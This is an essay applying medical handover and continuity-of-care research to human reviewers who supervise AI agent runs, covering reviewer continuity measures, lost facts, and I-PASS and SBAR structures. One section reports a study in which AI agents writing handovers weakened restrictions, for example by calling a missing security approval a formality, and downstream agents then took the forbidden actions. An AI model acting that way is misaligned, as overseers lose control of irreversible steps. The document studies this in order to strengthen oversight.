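In *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, Engström, André and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 studies from nine countries. They conclude, with moderate certainty, that seeing the same family doctor probably reduces premature deaths by 10% to 15%. The estimate comes from four studies of 5.6 million patients combined. In one of these, from Norway, patients who had kept their doctor for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying than patients who had been with theirs for one year.

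None of the 18 studies assigned patients to keep or change doctors. People who keep a doctor for 15 years have probably also lived in one place for a long time, and their practice may be better staffed. Either could be linked to better health, regardless of how well the doctor knows them.

The apparent effect can be large, as in a study of 4.7 million Danish adults. Prior, Vestergaard and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare fragmentation, multimorbidity, potentially inappropriate medication, and mortality*, counted each person's contacts with clinics and hospital departments over a year, then recorded deaths in the following year. People who had less than a quarter of their contacts with their usual provider died at 2.6 times the rate of people who had all their contacts with one provider, even after the researchers adjusted for age, income and 39 long-term conditions.

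Such a large ratio is suspicious. Somebody who becomes seriously ill sees specialists and visits hospital departments and emergency rooms, each of which counts as another provider. The illness then causes both the scattered care and the death, which is called confounding. Adjusting for diagnoses removes only part of it, because one person with heart failure can be much sicker than another. In the same study, people with 20 or more spells of hospital care died at 10.8 times the rate of people with none, and the number of departments they visited probably doesn't explain most of those deaths.

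The Danish records also didn't show which doctor a patient saw within a clinic, so a patient who saw five doctors at the same clinic would count as having perfect continuity.

Confounding can even reverse the result. Bentler, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *The Association of Longitudinal and Interpersonal Continuity of Care*, followed 1,219 older Americans for five years. Patients in the top third for share of visits to their usual doctor died at 2.3 times the rate of those in the bottom third. The researchers suggest that people see their doctor more regularly as they become seriously ill, which raises their continuity score. In Denmark, where the count included hospital departments, illness could push the same score down. Because the index gives such strong results in opposite directions, it probably reflects illness as much as continuity.

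Bentler and colleagues also asked patients how long they had been with their doctor. The third of patients who had been with their doctor longest died at about half the rate of the third with the shortest relationships. Billing records can show that a patient kept seeing the same doctor, but not whether the two knew each other well.

The Norwegian system is a closer match for agent review, because almost everyone there has a named family doctor, and doctors in the same practice share electronic records. In *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, Pahlavanyali, Hetlevik and colleagues (2024) studied about 182,000 patients with chronic diseases. Two-thirds had kept the same named doctor for four years and a third had changed. Over the next two years, 6.9% of those who had kept their doctor died, compared with 7.0% of those who had changed. In both groups,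 patients who had a smaller share of their appointments with their named doctor generally had a higher risk of death.

The researchers suggest that the records, and the new doctor's clear responsibility for the patient, prevent much of the harm a change of doctor would otherwise cause. Patients who changed doctors were two years younger on average, so the similar death rates could hide some harm. Still, the finding is encouraging for teams that keep full logs and put one person in charge of each run.

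### Patients whose hospital doctors change

Hospital studies are also hard to interpret because patients who stay longer go through more changes of doctor, and the sickest patients tend to stay longest. A simple comparison will therefore make changes of doctor look harmful even if they have no effect. A company could make the same mistake with its own records, since a run that goes wrong often takes longer and so passes through more reviewers.

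Junior doctors in teaching hospitals move to a new department every few weeks and hand over all their patients at once. *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients* (Denson, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) compared patients who went through such a handover with patients who didn't, at ten US veterans' hospitals. Those who did were more likely to die in hospital when the analysis included most patients, but not in a more restricted analysis.

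Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days*, avoided the problem of long stays by comparing 95,282 patients at four Toronto hospitals only on the first Monday after each patient's admission. For about a quarter of patients, the junior doctors changed on that day (or, in one year, on the Tuesday), and for the rest it was an ordinary working day. Both groups had been in hospital for about the same time, so long stays could not distort the comparison.

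Patients who had a change of doctor stayed in hospital 0.2 days longer on average. They were no more likely to die within a week (2.4% did, against 2.5% of the others) or to need intensive care. The stays may have been longer because new doctors hesitate to send home patients they have just met. If reviewers of AI agents behave similarly, changing reviewers during a run would slow approvals but might not let more mistakes through.

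Many American hospital doctors work in blocks of several days, so a patient who arrives a day or two before the end of a block will probably pass to another doctor, while one who arrives six or seven days before the end probably won't. *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021), a much larger study, compared these two groups across about 597,000 admissions. In both, 10.6% of patients died within 30 days of leaving hospital.

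Among the sickest quarter of patients, however, 27.8% of those who were likely to change doctors died, compared with 26.8% of those who weren't. The researchers call this result exploratory. The true effect of a handover could be larger, because late arrivals were only 64% more likely to see two doctors, so many of them saw only one and many of the other patients saw two.

Doctors' schedules also provide some evidence for continuity. *Variation among hospitals in the continuity of care for older hospitalized patients* (Goodwin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study by the same researchers, in which patients were less likely to die after discharge if their doctors usually worked several days in a row. Comparing schedules avoids the bias that arises because complications bring in extra doctors, though doctors who work in blocks may differ in other ways.

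### Anaesthetists who leave during an operation

Reviewing a live agent is more like an anaesthetist's work than a family doctor's. One person watches a process that mostly goes as expected, and has to act quickly when it doesn't. Sometimes a second anaesthetist takes over partway through and the first does not return.

Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 13 observational studies and one randomised trial of changes of anaesthetist during surgery. The largest observational study covered 313,066 major operations in Ontario, Canada, 1.9% of which involved a complete handover. In that study, 44% of patients whose anaesthetist changed died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of the others.

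But the operations with a handover were also longer, averaging 321 minutes compared with 199 for the rest, and were more often urgent. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, the rates of bad outcomes were 36% with a handover and 29% without. For deaths alone, they were 3.9% and 2.7%. If handovers caused the whole remaining gap in bad outcomes, every 15 handovers would lead to one more patient with a bad outcome.

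Zou and colleagues report a larger average effect, a 44% higher risk of death or complications across eight studies. This figure is hard to accept because only one of the eight had an adjusted estimate that high, and the others ranged from an 11% reduction to a 23% increase. Those estimates can't average to a 44% increase, so the calculation probably included some unadjusted results.

The randomised trial, HandiCAP, did not find the same harm. Meersch-Dini and colleagues enrolled 1,817 patients at 12 German centres between 2019 and 2021. All had serious illnesses and were due for major surgery lasting at least two hours. They were randomly assigned either to keep the same anaesthetist throughout the operation or to be handed over to another. According to a congress report by the European Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care, 30% of patients with a handover died, returned to hospital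 or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 33% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial was much smaller than the Ontario study, but its size doesn't explain the disagreement, because the two margins of error don't overlap. The trial's runs from about 7 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to about 2 points more. The Ontario estimate was 7 points more, with a margin of 4.5 to 9. The trial is much less conclusive about deaths alone. With about 890 patients in each group, an increase like the one in Ontario would mean about 11 extra deaths, and random variation could easily mask a difference that small.

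Confounding probably explains part of the gap. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* points out that the length of an operation is linked to both handovers and complications. An operation that runs into trouble takes longer, so it is more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. The Ontario researchers could adjust for the operation's length but not for what went wrong during it. Some anaesthetists may also have left because they were ill or exhausted, in which case their care before the handover could have harmed the patient. Assigning handovers at random removes these problems.

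The handovers in the two studies also differed. In Germany, a senior anaesthetist supervises three or four operating rooms, so someone who knew the case was probably still available after the change. In Canada, one doctor typically looks after one patient directly. The trial left out nights and weekends, when tiredness may matter more. In a talk summarised on the website Rethinking Clinical Trials, Meersch-Dini said the researchers told anaesthetists what information to pass on, but not how. Those instructions could have made the handovers better than usual, even though none of the centres had a standard procedure.

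The trial is the better evidence on whether a planned daytime change does harm. It gives much less reason to think a change is safe at three in the morning, when nobody who remains has seen the case. For agents, this suggests that routine shift changes are less worrying than losing the only person who understands a run.

### Measuring continuity in a run

A team has to measure continuity before it can study the effect. Prior and colleagues used three measures that work equally well for agents. Let *N* be the number of checks in a run and *n*ᵢ the number that reviewer *i* carried out.

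**Usual-provider share** is the proportion of checks done by the person who did the most:

largest *n*ᵢ ÷ *N*

**The Bice-Boxerman index** is the chance that two different checks, picked at random from the run, had the same reviewer:

(sum of *n*ᵢ² − *N*) ÷ (*N* × (*N* − 1))

**Sequential continuity** is the proportion of checks, after the first, that had the same reviewer as the check just before:

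number of checks with the same reviewer as the previous one ÷ (*N* − 1)

Suppose a run has ten checks. Reviewer A does five of them, B three and C two. In one version they work in shifts, in the order AAAAABBBCC. In another they share a queue, and the order is ABACABABCA. To calculate the Bice-Boxerman index, we first add the squares of the reviewers' counts, which gives 25 + 9 + 4 = 38. Subtracting the 10 checks and dividing by 10 × 9 = 90 gives 0.31 for both orders.

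| | Shifts: AAAAABBBCC | Shared queue: ABACABABCA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual-provider share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bice-Boxerman index | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sequential continuity | 7/9, or 0.78 | 0 |
| Changes of reviewer | 2 | 9 |
| Earlier checks done by the person who does the last one | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Two measures are the same for both orders because they don't account for who followed whom. Sequential continuity is much higher for the shifts, which have two handovers instead of nine. But the shared queue does better in the last row. If the tenth check is the irreversible one, with shifts C does it after only one earlier check, while with the shared queue A does it after four, including the first. A team should look at sequential continuity if it is worried about losing information at each change, and at how much the deciding reviewer has seen if it is worried about one important decision.

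All three measures also weight every check equally. If A approves 20 harmless commands and C then approves the deletion of a database, the usual-provider share is 20/21, or 0.95, and sequential continuity is also 0.95. Both scores are high even though a reviewer new to the run made the only important decision. The measures also work poorly when there are few checks. Prior and colleagues calculated them only for people with at least four contacts, and many short runs have fewer checks than that.

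### When a fresh reviewer may do better

A reviewer who has followed a run all day may have stopped questioning it. One who approved the plan in the morning has a motive to believe in the afternoon that it is still working. Engström and colleagues mention a similar risk for family doctors, who may avoid difficult subjects with patients they know well and so delay a diagnosis.

The most direct medical evidence is *Nighttime Cross-Coverage is Associated with Decreased ICU Mortality* (Amaral, Barros and colleagues, 2014), a study of 629 admissions to one hospital's intensive care unit of patients who stayed for at least 48 hours. Patients were less likely to die when the doctor at night knew them only through a handover, possibly because the night doctor reconsidered treatments that the day doctor took for granted. But the study did not assign doctors at random, and the hospital may have had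 unusually good handovers or night doctors.

Evidence on short breaks during surgery supports the same conclusion. One study in the review by Zou and colleagues covered 140,754 operations at an American hospital. When another person covered for the anaesthetist during a break, the odds of death or serious complications were 7% lower. Complete handovers made no detectable difference. The covering colleague may notice something the anaesthetist missed, or the anaesthetist may come back more alert. Anaesthetists may also be more willing to take a break when the patient is doing well, which would explain the lower odds even if breaks had no effect.

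In the study by Farid and colleagues, mortality was higher among the sickest quarter of patients when a handover was likely, but there was no difference overall. The remaining patients must therefore have done slightly better when a handover was likely. This could be a benefit of fresh eyes, or the researchers may not have fully adjusted for differences between the groups.

This evidence is thin, and the intensive care and surgical studies both involve an extra person who covers temporarily before the usual one returns. Permanently replacing a reviewer is different. In the order AAAAABBBCC, three people work on the run, but only one reviews each check. B may notice a mistake that A approved, but only by going back over A's checks, which a busy reviewer has little reason to do.

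Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two tend to miss different things. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed one hidden defect in 9 of 12 cases and another in 1 of 12. If each type made up half of all defects, one reviewer would catch about 42% of them. If a second person checked everything independently, at least one of the two would catch 94% of the easier type and 16% of the harder type, or 55% overall. The second review doubles the reviewing work and adds 13 percentage points, about nine of which come from the easier type. For the harder type, a better test would probably help more than another reviewer.

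### What might carry over to agents

Continuity helps patients in some ways that have no obvious counterpart in agent review. According to Engström and colleagues, patients who see the same doctor repeatedly come to trust them and follow their advice more closely. A patient may also tell a familiar doctor something they would hide from a stranger. An agent's log contains the same entries whoever opens it, and an approved command runs the same way whoever approved it. Nobody knows how much of the 10% to 15% reduction in deaths comes from trust, so we cannot use that figure, or any share of it, to estimate the benefit of continuity in agent review.

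Knowledge of the case is more likely to carry over. A doctor who knows a patient can compare how they look today with how they usually do. A reviewer who has watched an agent work through a project may notice that it has started editing files it had no reason to touch. But this knowledge comes from paying attention. Someone who has clicked through 50 prompts without reading them has perfect continuity on all three measures but knows almost nothing about the run. Bentler and colleagues' contrast between billing records and patients' own reports is a reason not to confuse measured continuity with knowledge of the case.

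Repeated contact with a patient also increases a family doctor's sense of responsibility, and staying with a run might do the same for a reviewer. A reviewer who will still be there when the run ends may take more care over what they approve at the start. When reviewers share a queue, each can assume that somebody else will catch a problem later.

Nobody appears to have tested any of this on agents. In the experiments by Anthropic, Yan, Dissanayake and colleagues, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person dealt with each item from beginning to end, so none of them compared a reviewer who had followed a run with one who joined halfway. Researchers could make that comparison fairly by choosing at random, halfway through long runs, which ones change reviewer. They could then plant one fault that a reviewer can recognise only by knowing the first half, and another that needs no such knowledge.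 If newcomers did worse on the first fault but better on the second, that would show that knowing the run's history and coming to it fresh each help.

Until someone does this, teams have to choose with incomplete evidence, as hospitals do. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, which covers intensive care in France, suggests that specialists work no more than five days in seven and that as few of them as possible care for each patient. Both suggestions rest on expert opinion, and the first makes the second harder to follow, because shorter stretches of work mean more changes of specialist.

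One person can usually review all of a short run, such as one that lasts 20 minutes. For longer runs, a reasonable compromise is to give each run a named owner who does not have to answer every prompt. Colleagues can answer routine questions from a shared queue, while the owner decides on irreversible steps and any change to the plan. This resembles the Norwegian system, in which patients sometimes see other doctors but one doctor remains responsible for them.

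But having someone stay on may help less than it seems. The Toronto hospitals tried moving the senior doctors' changeover to a different day from the junior doctors', so that somebody on the team would already know each patient. Manzoor and colleagues found no clear benefit from this.

The owner will also have to go home at some point. If an agent is due to switch a company to a new database at six o'clock and the owner's shift ends at half past five, the simplest solution is to move the switch to four or to the next morning.

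## What gets lost when the reviewer changes

If the switch to the new database has to happen at six, someone else must take over the run at half past five. Suppose the owner learned that afternoon that the latest backup had failed, and decided the agent must not delete the old database until the data team confirms a good copy. The owner may forget to mention the failed backup, or mention it only as "backup confirmation to follow", which sounds like paperwork rather than a reason to stop. Each reviewer may assume the other will chase the data team. The owner may also say that the error messages since lunch are harmless, and the new reviewer may stop reading them.

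Researchers have often measured how many facts a handover loses. They have only recently measured how restrictions weaken, and most of the evidence on unowned tasks and inherited conclusions comes from single cases and interviews.

### How quickly facts disappear

Patient Safety Solutions' *Pass it on…How a kid's game can mold good handoffs* describes a 2007 experiment by Bhabra and colleagues. Junior doctors passed on information about 12 fictional patients, with 20 facts for each, through a chain of five handovers. Some doctors only talked, some took notes as they listened, and some used a printed sheet with all the information on it.

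| Method | Facts left after five handovers | Out of 240 | Average share kept each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 2.5% | 6 | 48% |
| Speech and note-taking | 85.5% | 205 | 97% |
| Printed sheet | 99% | 238 | 99.8% |

The last column assumes that the doctors lost the same share of the facts at every handover. If so, they lost about half the facts each time when they used speech alone.

The printed sheet was almost certain to score well, because it contained all the facts from the start. Its score doesn't measure whether the fifth doctor would have picked out the one fact in 240 that mattered that night. The doctors also had no real patient to examine, so they couldn't use an examination to recover something a colleague forgot to mention.

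Small losses add up over a long case. *For Residents, by Residents*, which describes a handover tool for an American community hospital, cites an estimate of 15 handovers in a five-day stay. If each handover lost facts at the note-takers' rate, fewer than two-thirds would remain after all 15, unless somebody went back to the records.

Written notes also go out of date. The same paper cites research in which half of handover documents became inaccurate or outdated within six hours on an average night shift, mostly because the patient's medication had changed. An agent can make far more changes than that in half an hour. The paper adds that people often overestimate how well a handover conveyed information, so a departing reviewer's feeling that the handover was clear is weak evidence that it was.

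Facts left out of handovers cause problems on real wards. *Exploring a weak link in hospital care* (Today's Hospitalist, 2006) describes interviews with 26 junior doctors in Chicago who had looked after 82 patients. The researchers traced 25 near misses and harmful events to poor handovers, most often ones that left out critical information. The true number may be higher, since doctors can report a missing fact only if they discover it was missing.

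Sometimes a handover leaves out a whole patient. *Clinical handover communication at maternity shift changes and women's safety in Banjul*, which observed shift changes at three hospitals in the Gambia, found that nurses and midwives did not hand over 179 of the 845 women on the wards, about a fifth. The median handover session took four minutes, and at five shift changes the staff left before their replacements arrived. With AI agents, a screen that lists every run should prevent the same omission, provided it includes runs paused to wait for an answer.

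### The claim that handovers cause 80% of serious errors

Papers on handover often begin with the claim that 80% of serious medical errors come from handovers. The figure goes back at least to a press release by the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (2010), part of the organisation that accredits most American hospitals. The release gave 80% as an estimate of the share of serious errors that "involve miscommunication" when responsibility for a patient passes between caregivers, but it named no study and explained no method.

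A few months later, in *Tackling hand-off communications* (2011), the centre's project leader said that the Joint Commission's database of serious incidents supported the figure. But the database listed all communication breakdowns, not just those in handovers, as a leading cause. *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery* reports that communication failure of any kind was the primary cause of 65% of the incidents reported in 2006. "Primary cause" is a stricter test than "involve", but this is still weak support for a claim that handovers alone account for 80%.

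Later papers worded the claim more strongly. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* calls ineffective handovers "responsible for" 80% of serious errors. *Passing the Baton* (Kent, Tuptuk and Becker, 2026), a study of cybersecurity teams, presents the figure as the result of a 2012 investigation. That year, the Joint Commission's centre repeated its earlier estimate when it launched a handover tool.

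In 2010, the centre measured handovers at ten hospitals and found that more than 37% were defective, meaning that the person taking over could not safely care for the patient. This figure doesn't measure what share of errors began with a handover.

More recently, Joint Commission's *Reducing Handoff Communication Failures and Inequities in Healthcare* (2024) estimated that 67% of communication errors relate to handovers. Even if exactly one communication error contributed to every serious medical error, handovers would be involved in 67% of serious errors, not 80%. Most measurements suggest that communication plays a part in far fewer than all cases. It was a factor in 49% of a sample of malpractice claims described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Communication Failures and Malpractice* (2022), and in 60 of 444 surgical claims (14%) cited in *Does Checklist Implementation Improve Quantity of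 Data Transfer*. Many harmed patients never sue, so claims are a poor sample of errors, but these figures at least come from counting cases.

Another 80% figure comes from *A String of Mistakes* (Woolf, Kuzel and colleagues, 2004), which studied 75 error reports by 18 American family doctors. Miscommunication made up 80% of the errors that led to further errors. Miscommunication here included missing records and mishandled messages from patients, so this figure isn't about handovers either.

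Their reports show why such percentages are hard to interpret. In one case, staff attached the wrong patient's laboratory results to a letter. The doctor didn't check whose results they were, misjudged the patient's cholesterol, and delayed treatment. An investigator could blame the mix-up, the missing check or the diagnosis, and could reasonably say the error involved all three. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, notes that handover failures usually contribute to harm alongside other failures. So even a correct figure for errors that involve a handover would not show how many of them a perfect handover would prevent.

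Some researchers think the emphasis on communication has gone too far. PSNet's *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to communication* (2019) summarises a review by Clapper and Ching, in which communication errors were common in only 3 of 42 studies. Mistaken actions and omissions were more frequent. But these categories can overlap. A doctor may omit a test because nobody mentioned that it was due.

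### How a firm restriction becomes a suggestion

A handover can keep a fact but lose what the fact requires. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in handovers between AI agents, with no human participants. The result still matters for human reviewers because an agent may write the summary that a new reviewer reads first.

The researchers invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data, that could not go ahead until something else had happened. A model that could see the full policy identified the obstacle, and a model then wrote a handover. A model that saw the handover but not the policy chose the next action from a list. The first model had identified the obstacle correctly in all 1,296 trials, so any failure came from a later step.

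In one example, an agent had to send a summary prepared for a supplier before a deadline, but the required security approval was missing. The handover called the approval a formality that someone would complete afterwards. The last model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

Each altered handover had a matched control that kept the restriction intact. A handover counted as weakening the restriction if it dropped the restriction, left out details needed to act on it, or turned it into a caveat. The table gives the main results.

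| What the handover did | Restriction weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Carried the restriction over intact (controls) | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarised the work several times over | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted the restriction into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Put a deadline first | 34.2% | 28.3% |
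| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised the work but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summaries did the most damage to the text, but letting the next agent decide whether to check the approval led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because a vague summary doesn't particularly encourage the reader to go ahead, whereas "check the approval if you think it's needed" invites them to decide that it isn't.

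The researchers then tried to repair 64 of the handovers, nearly all of them damaged, which had led to a forbidden action 85% of the time. When they put back an explicit instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it, and a safe alternative, forbidden actions fell to zero.

A related test used newly written handovers and added back one missing item at a time. Stating only which condition was missing reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81% to 73%. Adding only the instruction to stop reduced it to zero. So a reviewer who writes "security approval missing" may not have conveyed that the next step is forbidden.

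Telling the last model to check for authorisation also cut forbidden actions from 85% to 1.6%. But the handover was still as misleading as before, so anyone who read it later without that instruction would face the same risk. A team that checks only whether a run ended safely could miss the misleading handover.

These rates don't show how often agents weaken restrictions in ordinary work. Sun and colleagues designed each condition to put a particular kind of pressure on the handover, and they simulated the repeated summaries within a single response. They also told the last model to trust the handover and not to treat a caveat as a reason to stop, which made a forbidden action much more likely once the restriction had become a caveat. Across all handover types, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one version of DS-V4-Pro did so 58% of the time.

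A person might have stopped to ask what "formality" meant. But someone who has just taken over ten runs and has a deadline may also read a caveat as permission, and we can't tell from the experiment how often that would happen.

### Open tasks and inherited conclusions

The wording that led to the most forbidden actions did not make clear who was responsible for getting the approval. Hospital staff are often unsure who is responsible for what. *Handoffs* (2008), a chapter in an American handbook for nurses, reports that only 23% of physicians could identify the nurse responsible for their patient, and only 42% of nurses could identify the responsible physician. In agent review, both reviewers may also expect the agent itself to contact the data team.

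A newcomer can also adopt a conclusion without the doubts that came with it. *Clinicians' voices* describes a junior doctor who took over a patient with a wound. The senior doctor had said that staff had explored the wound only superficially, and recommended exploring it carefully. The junior doctor didn't hear this clearly and didn't ask. He read the notes carefully but still believed that somebody had already explored the wound thoroughly and that he could close it if a scan was normal. He felt confident enough not to consult his seniors. When he heard the scan result by phone, he removed the patient's protective collar.

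The junior doctor did consult the record but remained mistaken. Once he believed that a colleague had done the exploration, he had no reason to search the notes for signs that it was incomplete. Something similar could happen to a reviewer who hears that an agent's error messages are harmless before reading the log. That would cancel the benefit of a fresh reviewer.

### Shift changes in cybersecurity teams

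The existing job closest to monitoring agents may be cybersecurity incident response, in which teams investigate and contain attacks on computer systems. These teams work from logs and alerts, may have to act quickly, and often pass unfinished cases to the next shift. Kent and colleagues interviewed six people who do this work in Britain, Morocco, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia.

Several of them keep the technical details in tickets, which are shared records with timestamped comments, and use the handover to point to the relevant tickets. This protects facts from the kind of loss seen in Bhabra's experiment, as long as somebody has had time to write them down.

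Analysts' notes are often incomplete or out of date at handover. One participant said that a note written at 9:00 a.m. might be wrong by 9:30, and that analysts on 12-hour shifts are bound to forget something. Another said that teams with too many incidents and too few staff don't fill in their notes right away. Overworked analysts also rush the handover because they want to go home. Handovers are therefore likely to be worst after the busiest shifts, when there is most to pass on.

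Long incidents cause a different problem because handovers accumulate. After three days and nights, a newcomer may need to read six of them to understand what has happened, and one participant said that teams start to ignore the older ones. By Thursday, no one on duty may have read the reason for a decision made on Monday, even if it is still in the record.

People also disagree about what belongs in a handover. New analysts may describe everything that happened, while others leave out an event because nothing came of it. Leaving it out can be a sensible way to save time, but an event that looked trivial on one shift may be the first sign of something that becomes obvious on the next.

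Participants particularly wanted to know why colleagues had reached their conclusions. One said that if the software doesn't let analysts tag and annotate their work, the second team can't tell why the first team made its decisions. For example, a team that sees only "false positive" beside an alert doesn't know whether a colleague traced the alert to a harmless program or guessed.

Responsibility can also pass to someone who cannot act on it. One participant described handing over requests that turned out to be outside the next team's remit or to need access that the team didn't have. A reviewer could do the same by leaving a decision about customer data to a colleague without the authority to make it.

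Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and nobody measured whether poor handovers led to missed attacks. Participants' experience also varied, and one organisation needed this kind of handover only about once every three months and had never developed a proper procedure. Still, the people interviewed described losing context and reasons even though their teams already have detailed logs and shared records.

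### What a complete log can restore

For plain facts, a log may be a better source than the person who is leaving. Bishop and colleagues had 13 students spend ten minutes playing a computer game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients, then write notes for a successor. The researchers estimated how much effort the missing or false information in each report would cause a successor, counting false information three times as heavily as missing information.

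The students' notes had a median cost of 1,151 units, compared with 275 for a report that software produced from the game's log. Combining the notes with the log preserved more useful information than either alone, but the median cost was 370, higher than for the software's report, apparently because the notes also added mistakes.

These are estimates, since no successor played on from the reports. The scoring also gave no credit for advice about strategy, though the students' notes contained a good deal of it. The researchers define such advice to include priorities, warnings and approaches that the writer had already ruled out. A log may record that a player visited a room three times, but not that the player now thinks the room is a waste of time.

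For the database run, the division might look like this:

| What the new reviewer needs to know | Whether a complete log contains it |
|---|---|
| Which commands the agent ran, and what happened | Yes |
| That the backup failed | Yes, if the agent ran or checked it |
| That the agent must not delete the old database yet | Only if someone typed this instruction |
| Why the last reviewer allowed an unusual command | Only if they wrote down the reason |
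| Which error messages seemed suspicious | No, unless they added a note |
| Which problem to deal with first | No |
| Who has agreed to call the data team | No |

If the answer is yes, the new reviewer still has to find the relevant lines, but they can pause the run and search, so they can often recover a forgotten fact. If the last reviewer had a suspicion and never wrote it down, the new reviewer can learn of it only by asking them, which may mean phoning them at home.

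Ownership depends on two people agreeing who will do what. If the departing reviewer types "data team to confirm backup" and leaves, the note will stay in the log, but nobody has agreed to contact the data team.

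## Writing a structured handover

A structured handover gives the departing reviewer a fixed list of things to cover, so that less depends on their memory. Hospitals have invented many such lists. Researchers for AHRQ, the US healthcare quality agency, looked for evidence on 12 of them and found that only I-PASS and SBAR had more than one study.

### What I-PASS and SBAR ask for

I-PASS has five items. The middle column below follows AHRQ's guidance, and the last column adapts it to an agent's run.

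| Item | For a patient | For a run |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, "watcher" or unstable | Whether the run can be left alone, may need attention, or needs it now |
| Patient summary | What brought the patient in, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan | The user's instruction, what the agent has done and what remains |
| Action list | Tasks, each with a deadline and an owner | The same, including calls to other teams |
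| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What is going on, and what to do if things change | What might go wrong, and what to do then |
| Synthesis by receiver | The person taking over sums up the case, asks questions and restates the tasks | The same |

Williams, Chien and Ribeira, who wrote a shortened I-PASS for busy emergency departments, define a "watcher" as a patient who even one clinician feels may be at risk of getting worse. A reviewer could likewise mark a run as a watcher because something about it bothers them. This is useful because the reviewer's hunch is unlikely to appear in the agent's log.

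SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment, and recommendation or request. AHRQ recommends it for framing any conversation, especially an urgent one. Suppose the person reviewing the database run phones the data team about the failed backup:

- **Situation:** "This afternoon's backup of the old customer database failed."
- **Background:** "An agent is moving us to a new database tonight, and its last step is to delete the old one."
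- **Assessment:** "I don't think we have a copy we could restore."
- **Request:** "Please make a new backup, and tell me by seven whether it worked."

SBAR suits this call because there is one problem and one request. I-PASS is better for handing over a whole run, which may have several open tasks and will need hours of supervision. Basic SBAR also has no step in which the listener repeats back what they heard, though some versions add one.

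### Why the receiver restates the case

NACHC's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2023), a summary of a teamwork course for health workers, lists five elements of a proper handover: a transfer of responsibility, clear information, spoken communication, acknowledgement by the receiver, and a chance to ask questions. A form can supply the clear information, but the other four elements require two people.

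The American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024) describes how to hand over a task. The sender asks a named person to do it. The receiver repeats the request, which also shows that they accept it, and the sender confirms or corrects the receiver's version. The receiver tells the sender when the task is finished.

Restating the case can also expose a wrong conclusion. The junior doctor described earlier believed that a colleague had explored a patient's wound thoroughly. If he had told the senior doctor, "So the wound is clear, and I can close it if the scan is normal," the senior doctor could have objected. Ticking a box marked "read and understood" would not have helped, because he thought he understood.

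But a successful readback does not prove full understanding, as Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) warn in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, a proposal for preserving human knowledge around AI systems. They suggest also asking the people taking over to apply what they have heard and to identify what is still unresolved. For the database run, the departing reviewer could ask, "What will you do if the data team doesn't answer?" Zhu and colleagues have not tested this, and they acknowledge that such checks take time.

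### Nine hospitals before and after I-PASS

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), a study of 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers counted errors for six months before the hospitals introduced I-PASS and for six months at the same time of year afterwards. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors decided which ones counted without knowing which period each came from.

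| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Other adverse events (harm from treatment without an error) | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. Harm that did not involve an error barely changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. If the later patients had just been healthier, that harm would probably have fallen too.

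The study had no comparison group, however, so other changes at these hospitals between the two periods could have contributed. The nurses who searched for errors also knew whether the hospital had introduced I-PASS yet, and may have searched less hard afterwards without meaning to.

The results varied widely between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though this could be due to chance. At the hospital with the largest improvement, they fell from 54.0 to 29.8. Leaving that hospital out reduces the overall fall from 23% to about 17%.

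Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not clearly fall at three of them, so a better handover doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, hardly changed.

The extra structure added little time. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. But the list was only one part of a larger programme. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop, spent an hour practising through role play and could take a computer course. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback. The hospitals also ran a campaign to change habits, with a logo and posters. In an interview with PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety website, Starmer described I-PASS as a structure built into every part of the programme.

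The study tested all of these measures together, so it can't show which of them mattered. A company that only copies the five headings into a form has adopted the easiest part of the programme, and the results from the nine hospitals don't show that this part works by itself.

### What happens with less training, or stricter tests

AHRQ's review found two randomised trials of I-PASS, both in intensive care. Neither found a significant effect on patient outcomes. But many of the outcomes they measured, such as length of stay and preventable deaths, may well stay the same even when a better handover prevents an error such as a missed dose. The trials therefore neither show that I-PASS fails nor confirm the before-and-after results.

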